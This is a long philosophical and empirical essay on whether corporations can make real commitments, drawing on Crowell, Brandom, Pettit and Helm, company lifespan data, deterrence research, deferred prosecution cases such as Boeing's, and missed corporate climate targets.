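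If this argument works, it shows that a person cannot avoid having to account for herself. It does much less to bind her to any particular commitment, because Crowell allows that she may abandon the role it belongs to. If she did, a town that had relied on her might still have a dirty river, even if she explained herself honestly.

The reply doesn't work for a company. Founders, directors or legislators set up every procedure by which a company answers for itself, and they can abolish those procedures. A company that gives up all its lines of business doesn't face the question of who to be, and its directors can wind it up. Crowell's second step requires a being whose own existence is an issue for it, and under premise 2 companies are not such beings. So Rouse's objection applies in full to a company that binds itself only by its own rules.

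Rouse's own view leaves more room for companies to have commitments. As Crowell reports it, Rouse thinks philosophers should ask how something already at stake in people's situation can have a hold on them, rather than how people commit themselves to things. He looks for the source of obligation in shared practices rather than in each participant's stance. When a company runs a mill beside a river, for example, whether children can swim downstream is part of what is at stake. On this view, the company's commitments could matter because of what the town stands to lose, even if the company's own existence does not matter to it.

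Southmill can also protect its pledge from its own board by signing a contract with the town. The company will then owe the cleanup no matter how the directors vote, because they can't release it from the contract on their own. Other people can keep a company's commitment in place after the company has lost interest, as Crowell thinks an inescapable responsibility does for a person.

But outside force alone would not do this either. Crowell discusses Odysseus, who had himself strapped to his ship's mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. For a strategist, this makes Odysseus a model of commitment. For Crowell, the straps only restrict what Odysseus can do, and they would no longer bind him if he slipped out. He says much the same about custom and punishment. Other people's frowns don't bind someone who doesn't mind them, and a law backed only by prison doesn't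 bind a revolutionary who doesn't mind prison, so something else has to make the law legitimate.

### Keeping score

For the American philosopher Robert Brandom, other people contribute more than force to a commitment. His 1994 book *Making It Explicit* treats conversation as a game in which every player keeps score on all the others, tracking what each is committed to and entitled to. People acknowledge their own commitments and attribute commitments to others, and Brandom holds that a commitment is a status that exists only within this practice.

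Brandom finds the idea in Hegel. In *PreHegelian Stages in the History of Normativity*, he says that Kant thought each individual becomes a responsible subject alone, and that Hegel made this a social achievement, in which people become responsible by recognising one another's authority to take on responsibilities and to hold others to theirs.

In a passage that Houlgate (2013) quotes, Brandom divides the authority over a commitment between the person who makes it and the people who hold them to it. On his account, whether I commit myself is up to me, and a commitment has no force over me unless I acknowledge it. But what I have committed myself to is not up to me in the same way, because other people settle it by holding me to it. In committing myself, I have at least implicitly given them that authority.

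Suppose the company has pledged to "clean up the river", then removes the visible sludge and leaves the mercury. Nobody forced it to make the pledge, but neither the company nor the town can now decide alone what "clean" means, even if the company would settle for "clean-looking" and the town wants water fit to drink. Brandom thinks no single player's score is final, and neither is the majority's. If the two sides disagree, they have to give reasons, perhaps in front of a judge.

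Brandom's account also covers the case behind Townsend's objection to Pettit, in which a company sincerely announces that there is no mercury in the riverbed and a laboratory then finds some. For Brandom, anyone who asserts something becomes responsible for justifying it if challenged. When the laboratory publishes its results, the company is still committed to its claim but no longer entitled to it, and others can demand that the company defend or withdraw it.

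A player here must be able to hold others responsible and be held responsible, but it doesn't need feelings or a life to lose. This requirement rules out the bottle robot, but companies can meet it. They chase debtors and complain about late deliveries, and Pettit observes that group agents hold one another legally responsible by suing and being sued. He adds that medieval thinkers had already emphasised how guilds, monastic orders, towns and parishes could act as legal persons.

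Brandom explains the practice of holding people to commitments partly in terms of sanctions, but these need not hurt, so his account need not bring back the bad man. He imagines a community where people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. The members might beat a trespasser with sticks, but they might instead bar him from a festival. The punishment for breaking one rule is then a change in what another rule allows him to do. Similarly, a council might stop accepting a company's own measurements as evidence at planning hearings, which would change the company's standing even if it did the company no harm.

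Laurier (2009) argues in *Making "Reasons" Explicit* that commitment and entitlement cannot be analogous to obligation and permission, as Brandom says they are, and that it is doubtful whether his notion of commitment is normative at all. The mercury case shows one difference. The company is committed to a claim it isn't entitled to, and there is nothing strange about that, but if it were obligated to do something it wasn't permitted to do, its obligations would conflict. So even if a company can be a player in Brandom's game, showing that it owes anybody a clean river may take a further argument. The accounts of promising that trace the obligation to raised expectations, or to a power to create obligations by declaring them, are attempts to supply that argument.

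Haugeland denied that existential commitment could be a status of this kind, but his objection does not extend to promises.

### Holding a company responsible to make it so

Parents sometimes hold teenagers responsible before they are fully capable of responsibility. They leave a sixteen-year-old in charge of the house for a weekend, tell her that they will hold her to account for its condition, and then do so. She may not yet have the foresight that would make blame strictly fair, but treating her as though she had it helps her acquire it. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit think that people can have the same reason for holding groups responsible, and they call it the developmental rationale.

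Pettit's argument from conversability does not need this rationale, which covers groups that are not yet fit to be held responsible. Suppose a paper company has never had any way of asking whether its waste wrongs anyone. The town writes to the company, rather than to the environment ministry, to demand an explanation. To answer the letter, the company needs to know what is in the river, so it starts taking samples. The council then asks what the company will do, and somebody needs the authority to say. The board has to discuss it, and may ask for a report before the next production line opens. The company now has people who can judge whether its waste wrongs anyone, people who know the relevant facts and people who can act on the judgment, so it roughly meets the three conditions of fitness that it failed before.

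This works only on something that can already respond to complaints. Complaining to a sunflower could not make it responsible, but the paper company can learn from the town's letters because it employs people who understand what a complaint is. The developmental rationale therefore explains how a group can become better at being responsible, but not how a group able to respond to complaints came to exist.

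It also gives the wrong kind of reason for saying that the company was to blame for the original waste. The parents scold their daughter because it will do her good, and they could have this reason even if she had not deserved the scolding. Likewise, even if blaming a company would improve it, that does not show that the company deserves blame now, or that its earlier promises were real commitments.

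A group may also learn a different lesson from the one its critics intended. A teenager whose parents punish every broken glass may learn to be careful, or to hide the pieces. If the town sues whenever the company admits a leak, the company may hire lawyers to make sure it admits nothing, and so develop into a company like Northmill. Pressure seems more likely to produce a company like Southmill if the people applying it ask for reasons and accept repairs as well as imposing penalties.

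An adult who learned to keep her word at sixteen will usually keep it without her parents watching, but a company's commitment can disappear if it closes its compliance department to save money or replaces its managers with people who never went through the scandal. Outside demands may therefore have to continue indefinitely to maintain the commitment they created.

### Causing a commitment and being part of it

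The developmental rationale treats outside pressure as a cause. The town's letters lead the company to adopt procedures, which could in principle continue if the letters stopped. On Brandom's account, other people's attitudes are part of what the commitment is. If nobody could attribute the commitment to the company and hold it to its terms, there would be no commitment, just as there could be no goals without the game of football.

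One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the outside element gone and see what is left. If a war closes the courts for five years in the middle of the cleanup, the chance of enforcement falls close to zero, and the company's promise stops being credible unless the company fears for its reputation. But it still owes the town the cleanup, and the town can sue when the courts reopen. If instead the courts stay open and the town council formally releases the company from its pledge, the obligation ends at once, even if the company goes on dredging because it hopes to sell the riverbank to a hotel.

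External accountability includes both penalties and the standing to make demands, which are different things. The role of each depends on which sense of commitment is meant.

| Sense of commitment | Penalties and loss of reputation | Others' standing to demand and release |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | part of the commitment, when they are what the speaker stakes | not needed |
| Normative | a cause of keeping it | part of the commitment |
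| Existential | at most a cause of taking it up | not needed, and excluded by Haugeland |

In the strategic sense, commitment is staking something on one's word, and the formula describes it fully. In the normative sense, whether the company is committed does not depend on the size of the fine or the chance of enforcement. In Haugeland's sense, pressure can only start the process of becoming committed, as when a student goes into medicine to please her father and later finds that she cares about it.

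Premise 3 is therefore true of strategic commitment almost by definition. It is true of normative commitment if external accountability means that others may rightly make demands on the company, but false if it means only that they can hurt it. The premise also needs organisation, because rightful demands are not enough. Creditors can make them on a dead person's estate, but the estate cannot acknowledge a debt or ask to be released from it. A company can do both, because its board can vote and its officers can write to the council.

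## What a corporation can lose

Companies go bankrupt, lose their names and are absorbed by other companies, and the people who run them work hard to prevent this. These facts count against premise 2 of the argument from corporations, that corporations have no existential stakes.

The paper company could lose its money, its mill or the permit that lets it discharge waste water. Another firm could buy it and end its independence, and its shareholders or a court could dissolve it. A company can also lose nearly everything except its legal existence. In 2002 an American jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by shredding documents about its client Enron. The firm gave up auditing listed companies, and most of its 85,000 staff left within months. When the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, Andersen still existed in law but had almost no staff.

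Some losses hurt a company less than they would hurt a person. A company with a ruined name can sometimes buy another company and use its name, which a person usually can't do. After one of its planes crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, the American airline ValuJet bought a smaller airline called AirTran and took its name.

### Whose assets are they?

The legal scholars Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* that a firm that signs separate contracts with thousands of workers, suppliers and customers needs someone with the authority to commit it and property that its creditors can take if it breaks a contract. They call this property its bonding assets. Individual people have both only because the law lets them bind themselves for the future and lets creditors seize what they own. A company differs from a person because its bonding assets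 are separate from its owners' property.

The separation protects the company from its owners' debts. Suppose Dora owns a tenth of the paper company and goes bankrupt after a bad property deal. Her bank can take her shares, but it can't seize a tenth of the mill or force the company to sell up. In an ordinary partnership, her bank could generally have forced the partners to wind up the business. The separation also protects the owners from the company's debts, which is called limited liability. If the company can't pay the town, the town can't take Dora's house.

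Limited liability is much better known, but Hansmann and Kraakman consider it less important. Owners could get something like it by writing it into the company's contracts. Without a law shielding the mill, every shareholder would need all her personal creditors to agree to shield it, which isn't practical. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) credits their theory with "unrivaled supremacy" among business law scholars.

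Because of this shield, the town can rely on the company's promise without looking into the finances of Dora or anyone who buys her shares next week. Hansmann and Kraakman note that creditors could instead threaten the managers or owners personally, with criminal penalties, shaming or a refusal to deal with them again. They think these threats are poor substitutes for bonding assets, particularly when a company has many, constantly changing shareholders. So a listed company mostly backs its promises with property, which legally belongs to the company itself.

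### A ceiling on the stake

Limited liability also puts a ceiling on what the company can lose. The credibility formula compares the expected penalty and the loss of reputation with the gain from breaking a promise. If *A* is what the company owns when the bill arrives, it can't pay more than *A*, so its promise is credible only when

*p* × min(*F*, *A*) + *R* > *G*

where min(*F*, *A*) is the smaller of the penalty and the assets. In the table, the company saves $40 million by not dredging and has no reputation to lose. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

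| Case | *p* | *F* | *A* | Expected loss | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample assets | 60% | 100 | 200 | 60 | dredges |
| Few assets | 60% | 100 | 50 | 30 | stops |
| Few assets, penalty ten times higher | 60% | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | stops |
| Few assets, better enforcement | 90% | 100 | 50 | 45 | dredges |
| Few assets, most of them paid out | 60% | 100 | 10 | 6 | stops |

A company with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, so a 60% chance of a $100 million penalty costs it an expected $30 million. That is less than the $40 million it saves by breaking its promise to dredge, and a heavier penalty makes no difference. To deter the company, the town would need more than an 80% chance of winning, or the company would need more than about $67 million in assets. If dredging cost over $50 million, even certain enforcement would not be enough.

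The last row shows how the board can reduce the most the company can lose. Suppose the $50 million includes the $40 million that the company should have spent on dredging. If the board pays out that $40 million as dividends before the town sues, only $10 million is left, and limited liability prevents the town from collecting from the shareholders' personal assets. Courts can sometimes reverse payments that leave a company unable to meet its debts, but the town would have to win that case too.

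The formula treats the loss of everything a company has as just another sum of money. A bankrupt person still has his health, his freedom and his friends, and he may keep a promise for fear of losing them. If a company's existence mattered to it apart from what it owned, the formula would need another term, and a poor company might still dredge for fear of closing. Premise 2 implies no such term exists.

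### How companies die

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) measured how long listed companies last. They used the sales reports of 26,561 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, excluding any that had never reported a sale. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

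Several thousand companies were still reporting when the data ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. Because leaving them out would make company lives look too short, Daepp and colleagues used survival analysis, which also counts incomplete lives. For example, a company that first reported in 2000 and was still reporting in 2009 counts as having survived for at least nine years. They estimated the half-life, the time it takes for half of a group of companies to disappear, at between 10.5 and 11.9 years with the incomplete lives included and 7 years without them. They summarize it as about a decade.

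A company's age made little difference. One that had reported sales for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had reported for ten. Adults become more likely to die with age because their bodies wear out, but companies apparently don't wear out. At a constant rate of about 10% a year, roughly one company in 22,000 would last a century and practically none would last two. Daepp and colleagues concede that this may conflict with the existence of much older firms, especially in Japan and Europe. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, went into liquidation in 2006.

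On these figures, the paper company has about an even chance of still being listed when its ten-year cleanup is due. But most deaths in the study were not failures. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of them, bankruptcy 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. Daepp and colleagues point out that merged companies often continue in some form inside another organisation.

Merck's history shows how little such a death can change. In 2009 it merged with a rival, Schering-Plough, in a deal that made Schering-Plough the parent company and renamed it Merck. The company that had made the 1987 pledge became its subsidiary, and the donations continued.

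### Is a company precarious?

A working business seems precarious in the way living things are, because it has to keep itself going. The paper company's mill would soon stop running if the company's own staff stopped buying wood, paying wages and replacing people who retire. Four kinds of company show where the resemblance fails.

A shell company has a name and a registration number but no staff and no business. It can last for decades if somebody files a form and pays a fee once a year. Nobody in it forms views or checks decisions, so it isn't a group agent on List and Pettit's account, but it is a legal person and can sign a contract with a town. A legal person can therefore continue to exist without the upkeep that a business needs.

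Construction firms that build a bridge together often set up a separate company for the job and dissolve it afterwards. This company can make plans, sign contracts and answer complaints while it lasts, so it may well be a group agent. If it had a stake in its own survival, it would have a reason to build slowly. But its members will count closing it on time, with the bridge open, as a success.

A firm that merges may also end successfully. The Delaware Supreme Court decided *Revlon Inc v MacAndrews And Forbes Holdings Inc* (1986) after Pantry Pride tried to buy the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon's directors had given their preferred bidder, Forstmann Little, terms that effectively ended the bidding. The law firm Bracewell's *Revlon in Review* (2024) quotes the court's reasoning that, once a break-up had become inevitable, the board's duty changed from "the preservation of Revlon as a corporate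 entity" to getting the best price for the stockholders. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide* (2022, updated in June 2026) still says directors should take reasonable steps to get the best price available.

Revlon's directors could properly try to preserve the company until its sale became inevitable. But Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, argues that any such effort had to be for the stockholders' benefit, and complains that eminent law professors have denied this for decades. If Miller is right, Delaware law never treats a business corporation's survival as an end in itself.

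The fourth kind is a charity that closes when it has achieved its aim. If river blindness disappeared everywhere, the Mectizan Donation Program could close, and its staff would probably celebrate.

Some organisms also sacrifice themselves for something else, as Pacific salmon do when they die after spawning. But nobody assigned salmon their goals, just as nobody had to tell bacteria that more sucrose is better than less. Founders gave the bridge company its goal, and they could have given it a different one or extended its life to build a second bridge. The value of a company's survival therefore depends on purposes that people set and can change.

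Existential stakes can also concern identity. *Giving a Damn*, a review of a book of essays on Haugeland, reports William Blattner's view that someone who takes full ownership of a social role puts her self-conception at risk. Nokia began in 1865 as a Finnish pulp mill. It later made rubber boots and then mobile phones, sold its phone business in 2014 and concentrated on network equipment. Many of its engineers must have felt that they lost part of themselves in the sale, but the company seems to have changed products without any such loss.

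### Acting to survive

Some organisations do try to survive. Franklin Roosevelt founded the American charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to combat polio. A vaccine became available in 1955, and within a few years the charity had turned to birth defects instead of closing.

The blog post *Do ogregores give a damn?* (2023), which uses "ogregores" to mean social institutions, argues that organisations care about their existence because they act to survive and grow. It starts from Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. Since we can't be sure of anyone's inner states except our own, the post argues, a better test of caring is whether something behaves as if it cares. It also holds that anything that acts to bring about some states of the world and avoid others gives a damn by definition.

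By that definition the bottle robot cares about bottles, which sets a very low bar for caring. On the functionalists' stricter test, a thing must protect what it cares about and give up other things for it. Some companies pass this test for their own survival. They build up reserves, look out for hostile bidders and sell a profitable division to save the rest. The bridge company fails it, so being a company is not enough to have a stake in survival.

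Another, simpler explanation for why companies try to survive is that their managers want to keep their jobs. One could test between the two explanations by looking for companies that refuse to be sold even when their managers would profit from the sale. The British newspaper the *Guardian* belongs to the Scott Trust, whose purpose is to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity. A director who stood to gain from selling the paper would still have to ask whether the sale served that purpose. People can therefore build an organisation that treats something's survival as an end in itself, and on a functional account premise 2 may be false of such organisations.

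This helps the town less than one might expect. A company that cared above all about surviving would stop dredging if dredging threatened to bankrupt it. Haugeland's kind of caring requires a willingness to take that risk. *Giving a Damn* (Kraatz 2017), another review of the same book, quotes the editors' remark that truth is possible because people are "willing to risk all". A company that would do anything to survive has a stake in its existence, but it could never risk everything in this way.

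### Caring together

Perhaps a company's members do the caring. *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012) treats corporations as artificial creatures and describes it as hard to imagine how something without consciousness could feel empathy, shame or guilt. But a company already relies on its members' imagination and creativity, and it might rely on their moral sense too.

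The philosopher Bennett Helm developed an account of caring that could apply to groups in *Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring* (2017). He thinks caring about something means having a consistent pattern of emotions about it. *Communities of Respect*, Arruda's review of a book by Helm, describes Helm's example of being afraid when children play baseball near his car. The fear makes sense because the car is important to him, so he should also be relieved when the game moves away and annoyed when somebody scratches the door. If he never had these feelings, we would doubt that he cared about the car. Helm therefore rejects the blog post's view of caring. He says that a chess computer pursues goals without caring about them, and he calls such things "mere intentional systems".

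Such patterns can also span several people. If you resent me for breaking a rule, I ought to feel guilty and onlookers ought to feel indignant. If the onlookers are indifferent, they have failed to treat you as someone who deserves respect. Helm calls people whose emotions are connected in this way a community of respect, and he thinks that their feelings together make its rules binding on them.

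He uses this idea against Haugeland, who thought that each scientist has to take the risk of existential commitment individually. Helm's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Existential commitment means holding oneself to getting things right about an objective world.
2. An objective world is one that people share, so the standards for getting it right must be shared as well.
3. A person can answer to shared standards only if other people are able to hold her to them, through emotions such as trust, resentment and indignation.
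4. So people undertake existential commitment jointly, and they are committed to one another as well as to the world.

Suppose a chemist gets an impossible reading and quietly deletes it. On Haugeland's view, she has failed to take responsibility for her own understanding of the world. Helm thinks she has also let down her colleagues, and that she could not have taken that responsibility if nobody had been able to hold her to it.

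Step 3 is the doubtful one. A naturalist alone on an island could still go back to check whether the animal she took for a deer was a cow. Helm could reply that the naturalist learned to do this from other people, but then she needed a community only to become committed, not to stay committed. According to the review that reports Blattner's view, Rebecca Kukla, another contributor, also thinks Haugeland too individualistic and rejects existential commitment for this reason.

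### Does a commercial company qualify?

If Helm is right, a group of people can be existentially committed together, and premise 2 might be false of some companies. Haugeland probably would have disagreed. According to a review of *Dasein Disclosed*, his posthumous book on Heidegger, he listed General Motors with marriage and the common law as institutions governed by shared norms, and described individual people as "units of accountability".

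Arruda illustrates Helm's communities with volunteers at an animal shelter, who remind one another to turn up for their shifts and accept that no one person should always have to clean the kennels. Each can make such demands because the rules belong to all of them. In the paper company, a foreman can tell a worker to clean the tanks because the board gave him that power, and the worker does it because she is paid to. She may never have thought of the rules as hers. Most shareholders have never met one another and can sell their shares at any time.

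Szanto, in *Why Should We Give a Damn?*, adds that people share an emotion only if the same concern lies behind it and each person's feeling affects the others'. When the river runs clean, an investor may be pleased because the lawsuit has gone away and an engineer because children can swim. Both are pleased, but they don't share the emotion. The directors also can't come to share guilt by resolving to feel it as a board, though Gilbert's account would allow this. Szanto endorses the objection that emotions show what people actually care about, whatever they have committed themselves to caring about. This agrees with Pettit's point that nobody can pledge a desire.

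There are also doubts about whether any group can care in Helm's sense. He objects that on theories like Bratman's and Gilbert's, the group itself does not find its aims worthwhile. The lecture slides *Aggregate Animals, Aggregate Subjects* ask how a group could. A Portuguese man o' war is a single creature made of many polyps, but the polyps are physically attached, and people are not. Helm answers that emotions connect people. This is plausible for two friends or a family, but it gets harder to believe as the group grows and its members stop knowing one another.

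Small groups within a company, such as a dredging crew or a research laboratory, may meet Helm's conditions. The three workers who own their workshop may meet them too, but only in their case are the company and the community the same group. If a rival buys the paper company and keeps the laboratory, the chemists can go on holding one another to the same standards under a new name. If the company instead replaces the chemists one by one with people who care only about their pay, the community disappears while the company survives. The chemists stand to lose their way of working together, and the company's survival matters to them mainly as a means to that.

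Members' caring can also work against a company's commitments. Arruda objects that Helm's patterns show only whether people's emotions are consistent, not whether they are appropriate. A sales team that admires colleagues who hide leaks and despises those who report them has a consistent pattern of emotions.

Premise 2 therefore holds for an ordinary listed company, whose survival is a means to its owners' ends and whose members mostly don't jointly care about it. It is less secure for a worker-owned workshop or an organisation like the Scott Trust. Even where it holds, rules like Southmill's need officers who take them seriously, and those officers have stakes. So the corporate case shows that an agent can commit itself without existential stakes, but not that the commitment would last if nobody involved had such stakes.

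## How well corporations keep commitments under enforcement

If outside accountability holds companies to their word, they should keep commitments where penalties and scrutiny are strong and let them lapse where nobody checks. Researchers have studied corporate law-breaking for decades, but nearly all their work measures compliance, or whether a company did what a rule required. A company can comply without being committed, as Northmill did until the price of dredging doubled.

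It is hard to tell whether a company is committed to a promise or merely complying until compliance becomes expensive or inspections stop. The most useful evidence therefore comes from companies for which keeping a promise had become expensive and breaking it was fairly safe. Conduct is still an imperfect guide to commitment. Some companies keep promises that turn out to cost nothing, and others break promises they took seriously because they run out of money. Obeying the law also differs somewhat from keeping a promise. Pettit would say that a company that has never objected to the law has a virtual commitment to obey it, but few companies have pledged to follow each regulation.

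### What deters companies

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of legal measures against corporate crime. It covered new laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policies significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations reduced offending consistently.

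*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), the longer review behind this article, contains the figures for companies. In the table, a positive effect means less crime. Snapshot studies compare companies at one point in time, and the others follow them over several years. A "difference" is the gap, in standard deviations, between companies with and without the measure.

| Measure | Type of study | Estimates | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
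|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laws | snapshot, difference | 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punishment | snapshot, correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punishment | snapshot, difference | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punishment | over time, correlation | 2 | −0.05 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulatory policy | snapshot, correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | snapshot, difference | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
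| Regulatory policy | over time, correlation | 4 | −0.17 | −0.61 to 0.27 |
| Regulatory policy | over time, difference | 2 | 0.48 | −0.39 to 1.35 |
| Mixtures | snapshot, correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punishment alone had no reliable effect in any type of study. Mixtures of measures did, but the correlation of 0.11 is weak and would account for only about 1% of the variation in offending. Studies of regulatory policy had conflicting results. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation may provoke defiance. Another possible explanation is that inspectors return to companies where they have already found offences, so more inspection goes with more recorded offences.

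Studies without experiments or statistical controls tended to find more deterrence, which is a reason to doubt the positive results. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) warned in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* that pooling studies is problematic when a field lacks a clear definition of its subject.

In the credibility formula, doubling the chance of enforcement does as much as doubling the penalty, but the evidence supports inspection slightly more than punishment. Schell-Busey and colleagues favour consistent inspections that include cooperation or education. Inspectors who work this way raise the odds of a fine, but they also tell a company what is in its waste water and return to see what it has done about it. The developmental rationale would predict that this feedback helps, but the formula has no term for it. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a handbook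 chapter that relies heavily on the meta-analysis by Schell-Busey and colleagues, reports that fines seem to work only in the short term and only when they are very high.

A later review, *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), examined 33 studies that each covered at least five years. Some found that companies reoffended less after new laws or criminal sanctions, while others found that sanctions made little difference to companies that broke environmental rules.

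A small share of companies commits much of corporate crime. One study in the review covered 567 Dutch firms, all subject to European rules on sites that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The 11% of firms with forty or more violations between 2007 and 2021 committed about a third of the total. All the firms faced the same rules, so part of the difference probably came from inside them. Size may explain some of it, because a company with more plants has more chances to break a rule. Another study in the review found that companies offended less after a change of chief executive, which suggests that conduct depends on who is in charge as well as on procedures.

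### The deterrence trap

Fines may fail to deter a crime when the fine needed is more than the company can pay. The American law professor John Coffee (1981) called this the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn*. In his example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to be $12.5 million to cancel the expected gain, but the company doesn't have that much.

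This is the same asset cap, but Coffee also worried about fines below it. A heavy fine may lead a company to close a plant or stop paying its suppliers, which hurts people who had no part in the crime. A judge who foresees this may impose a lighter fine, and the company can count on that. Coffee suggested that courts could make companies pay in newly issued shares. Share value depends on future profits as well as present cash, so a company could pay more this way, and the cost would fall more on its shareholders than on its workers. *Clockwork Corporations* (Diamantis, 2018) argues that the trap still operates. Many companies might not survive the punishment that current theories call for, so prosecutors punish them too little.

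The usual example is Arthur Andersen. According to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*, the firm received a light sentence of a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. Losing its clients destroyed it. In the credibility formula, the loss of reputation far outweighed the penalty, because an auditor sells little besides its reputation.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* summarises the account of Samuel Buell, a law professor who had worked on the Enron prosecutions. He says prosecutors offered Andersen an agreement that required no guilty plea, and offered it again after the indictment. Andersen refused both times and insisted that the government clear it of wrongdoing. Buell does not conclude that prosecutors should never indict a firm.

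Andersen's collapse was also unusual. Gabriel Markoff found 51 listed companies that American courts convicted between 2001 and 2010. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 of them were still in business and listed on the same exchange. Shirley's *Crime and Punishment* (2023) reports Markoff's conclusion that the convictions put none of the companies out of business. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff therefore urged prosecutors to seek more convictions.

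Markoff's sample may understate the danger. Prosecutors choose which companies to convict, and after 2002 they may have spared those they thought would not survive. The sample also covers only listed companies, so it leaves out Andersen, which was a partnership. Shirley notes that a conviction can cripple banks, drug companies and firms that depend on government contracts. The trap is probably real for companies that need a licence or a clean name to do business, but much less serious for others. Fear of the trap has affected more companies than the trap itself, because it changed how prosecutors treat large firms.

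### Deferred prosecution

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge against a company but put it on hold. The company pays a penalty and promises to reform, often under an independent monitor who reports on its progress. Prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps its promises for a set period, often three years, and can take the case to court if it doesn't. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but prosecutors file no charge and no judge is involved. Outside accountability should be more likely to work here than in most settings, because the company makes a written promise to someone with the power to punish it.

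In *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019), the advocacy group Public Citizen argues that deferred and non-prosecution agreements do not stop companies from offending again. It counted 38 cases in which the Justice Department brought a new criminal action against a company that had signed one. The department punished the company for breaching its agreement in only seven of those cases, and only UBS, Barclays and Aibel Group faced full prosecution. The other companies were not punished for the breach, though they might still have been punished for the new crime. The count doesn't show whether the agreements reduced offending, because it includes no comparison with companies that pleaded guilty.

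Shirley studied listed American companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2003 and 2018, and compared changes in misconduct among those that signed agreements with changes among those that pleaded guilty. After signing, companies were less likely to face another criminal prosecution or action by the securities regulator over their accounts. But they were more likely to break federal, state and local regulations than the companies that had pleaded guilty.

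Shirley thinks the reforms that prosecutors demanded may explain the fall in prosecutions, which is plausible because the reforms can be expensive. Walmart paid $137 million under its 2019 agreement and estimated that it had spent more than $900 million on investigations and compliance improvements. However, prosecutors decide whom to prosecute, and they may not want to reopen a case they have presented as a success. Regulators who had no part in the agreement have less reason to hold back, so the rise in their findings may be the better guide to conduct.

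Gallo and colleagues (2023) found that companies committed fewer regulatory violations while a monitor was watching and more after the monitor left, a result Shirley reports and says she confirms. This is the pattern one would expect from Northmill. A company that had taken its promise as a reason of its own would have kept the reforms going, as Southmill's rules require. Some of the companies may have done so, but on average the improvement depended on the monitor's presence.

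In January 2021 Boeing entered such an agreement, which deferred its prosecution for deceiving the American aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and to strengthen its compliance programme over three years. In January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Boeing disputed this.

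Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. In May 2025 the Justice Department instead offered a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion, which let Boeing hire its own compliance consultant in place of an independent monitor. The judge doubted that dismissal served the public interest but dismissed the charge in November 2025, which left Boeing without a conviction over the crashes.

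The Justice Department in effect released Boeing from its promise. Boeing had lost a lot of money, so the commitment had some force. But relatives of the dead, many of whom opposed the deal, could not hold Boeing to the original agreement, because Boeing had made its promise to the government, not to them. Outside accountability depends on whether those with the right to enforce a commitment are willing to do so, and a company too important to punish can expect that willingness to weaken.

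### Climate targets that fell due

Companies set most climate targets voluntarily and can usually miss them without breaking any law. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced what happened to targets due in 2020, using companies' answers to an annual survey by CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. On average, these targets called for a cut of about 24%.

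Of the 1,041 companies in the sample, 633 (61%) reported that they had met their targets and 88 (9%) reported a shortfall. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on the target before the final survey, although they went on answering other questions. Some had replaced it with a more ambitious target for a later year. Others seem to have expected to fail. Jiang and colleagues checked the dropped targets that specified a total amount against the companies' own emissions figures, and found that 63% of those companies would have missed them. The pandemic explains little, because only 15% of the dropped targets disappeared in 2020. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair, which left its 2020 target out of that year's financial statements and set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

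Companies faced almost no penalty for missing a target. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Announcing the targets, however, had improved both media sentiment and environmental ratings, so companies benefited from making commitments even when they failed to keep them. Pettit's account assumes that listeners will remember what a company said and ask about it, but few people ask when a company quietly stops mentioning a target.

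Companies that admitted failure sometimes did worse than those that kept quiet. The three that attracted press coverage, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all acknowledged in their own reports that they had missed their targets. In the days around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's 4.2% after allowing for the wider market, and shareholders filed environmental proposals at both companies the next year. Two share price falls are weak evidence, but other companies could easily conclude that it is safer not to report a missed target.

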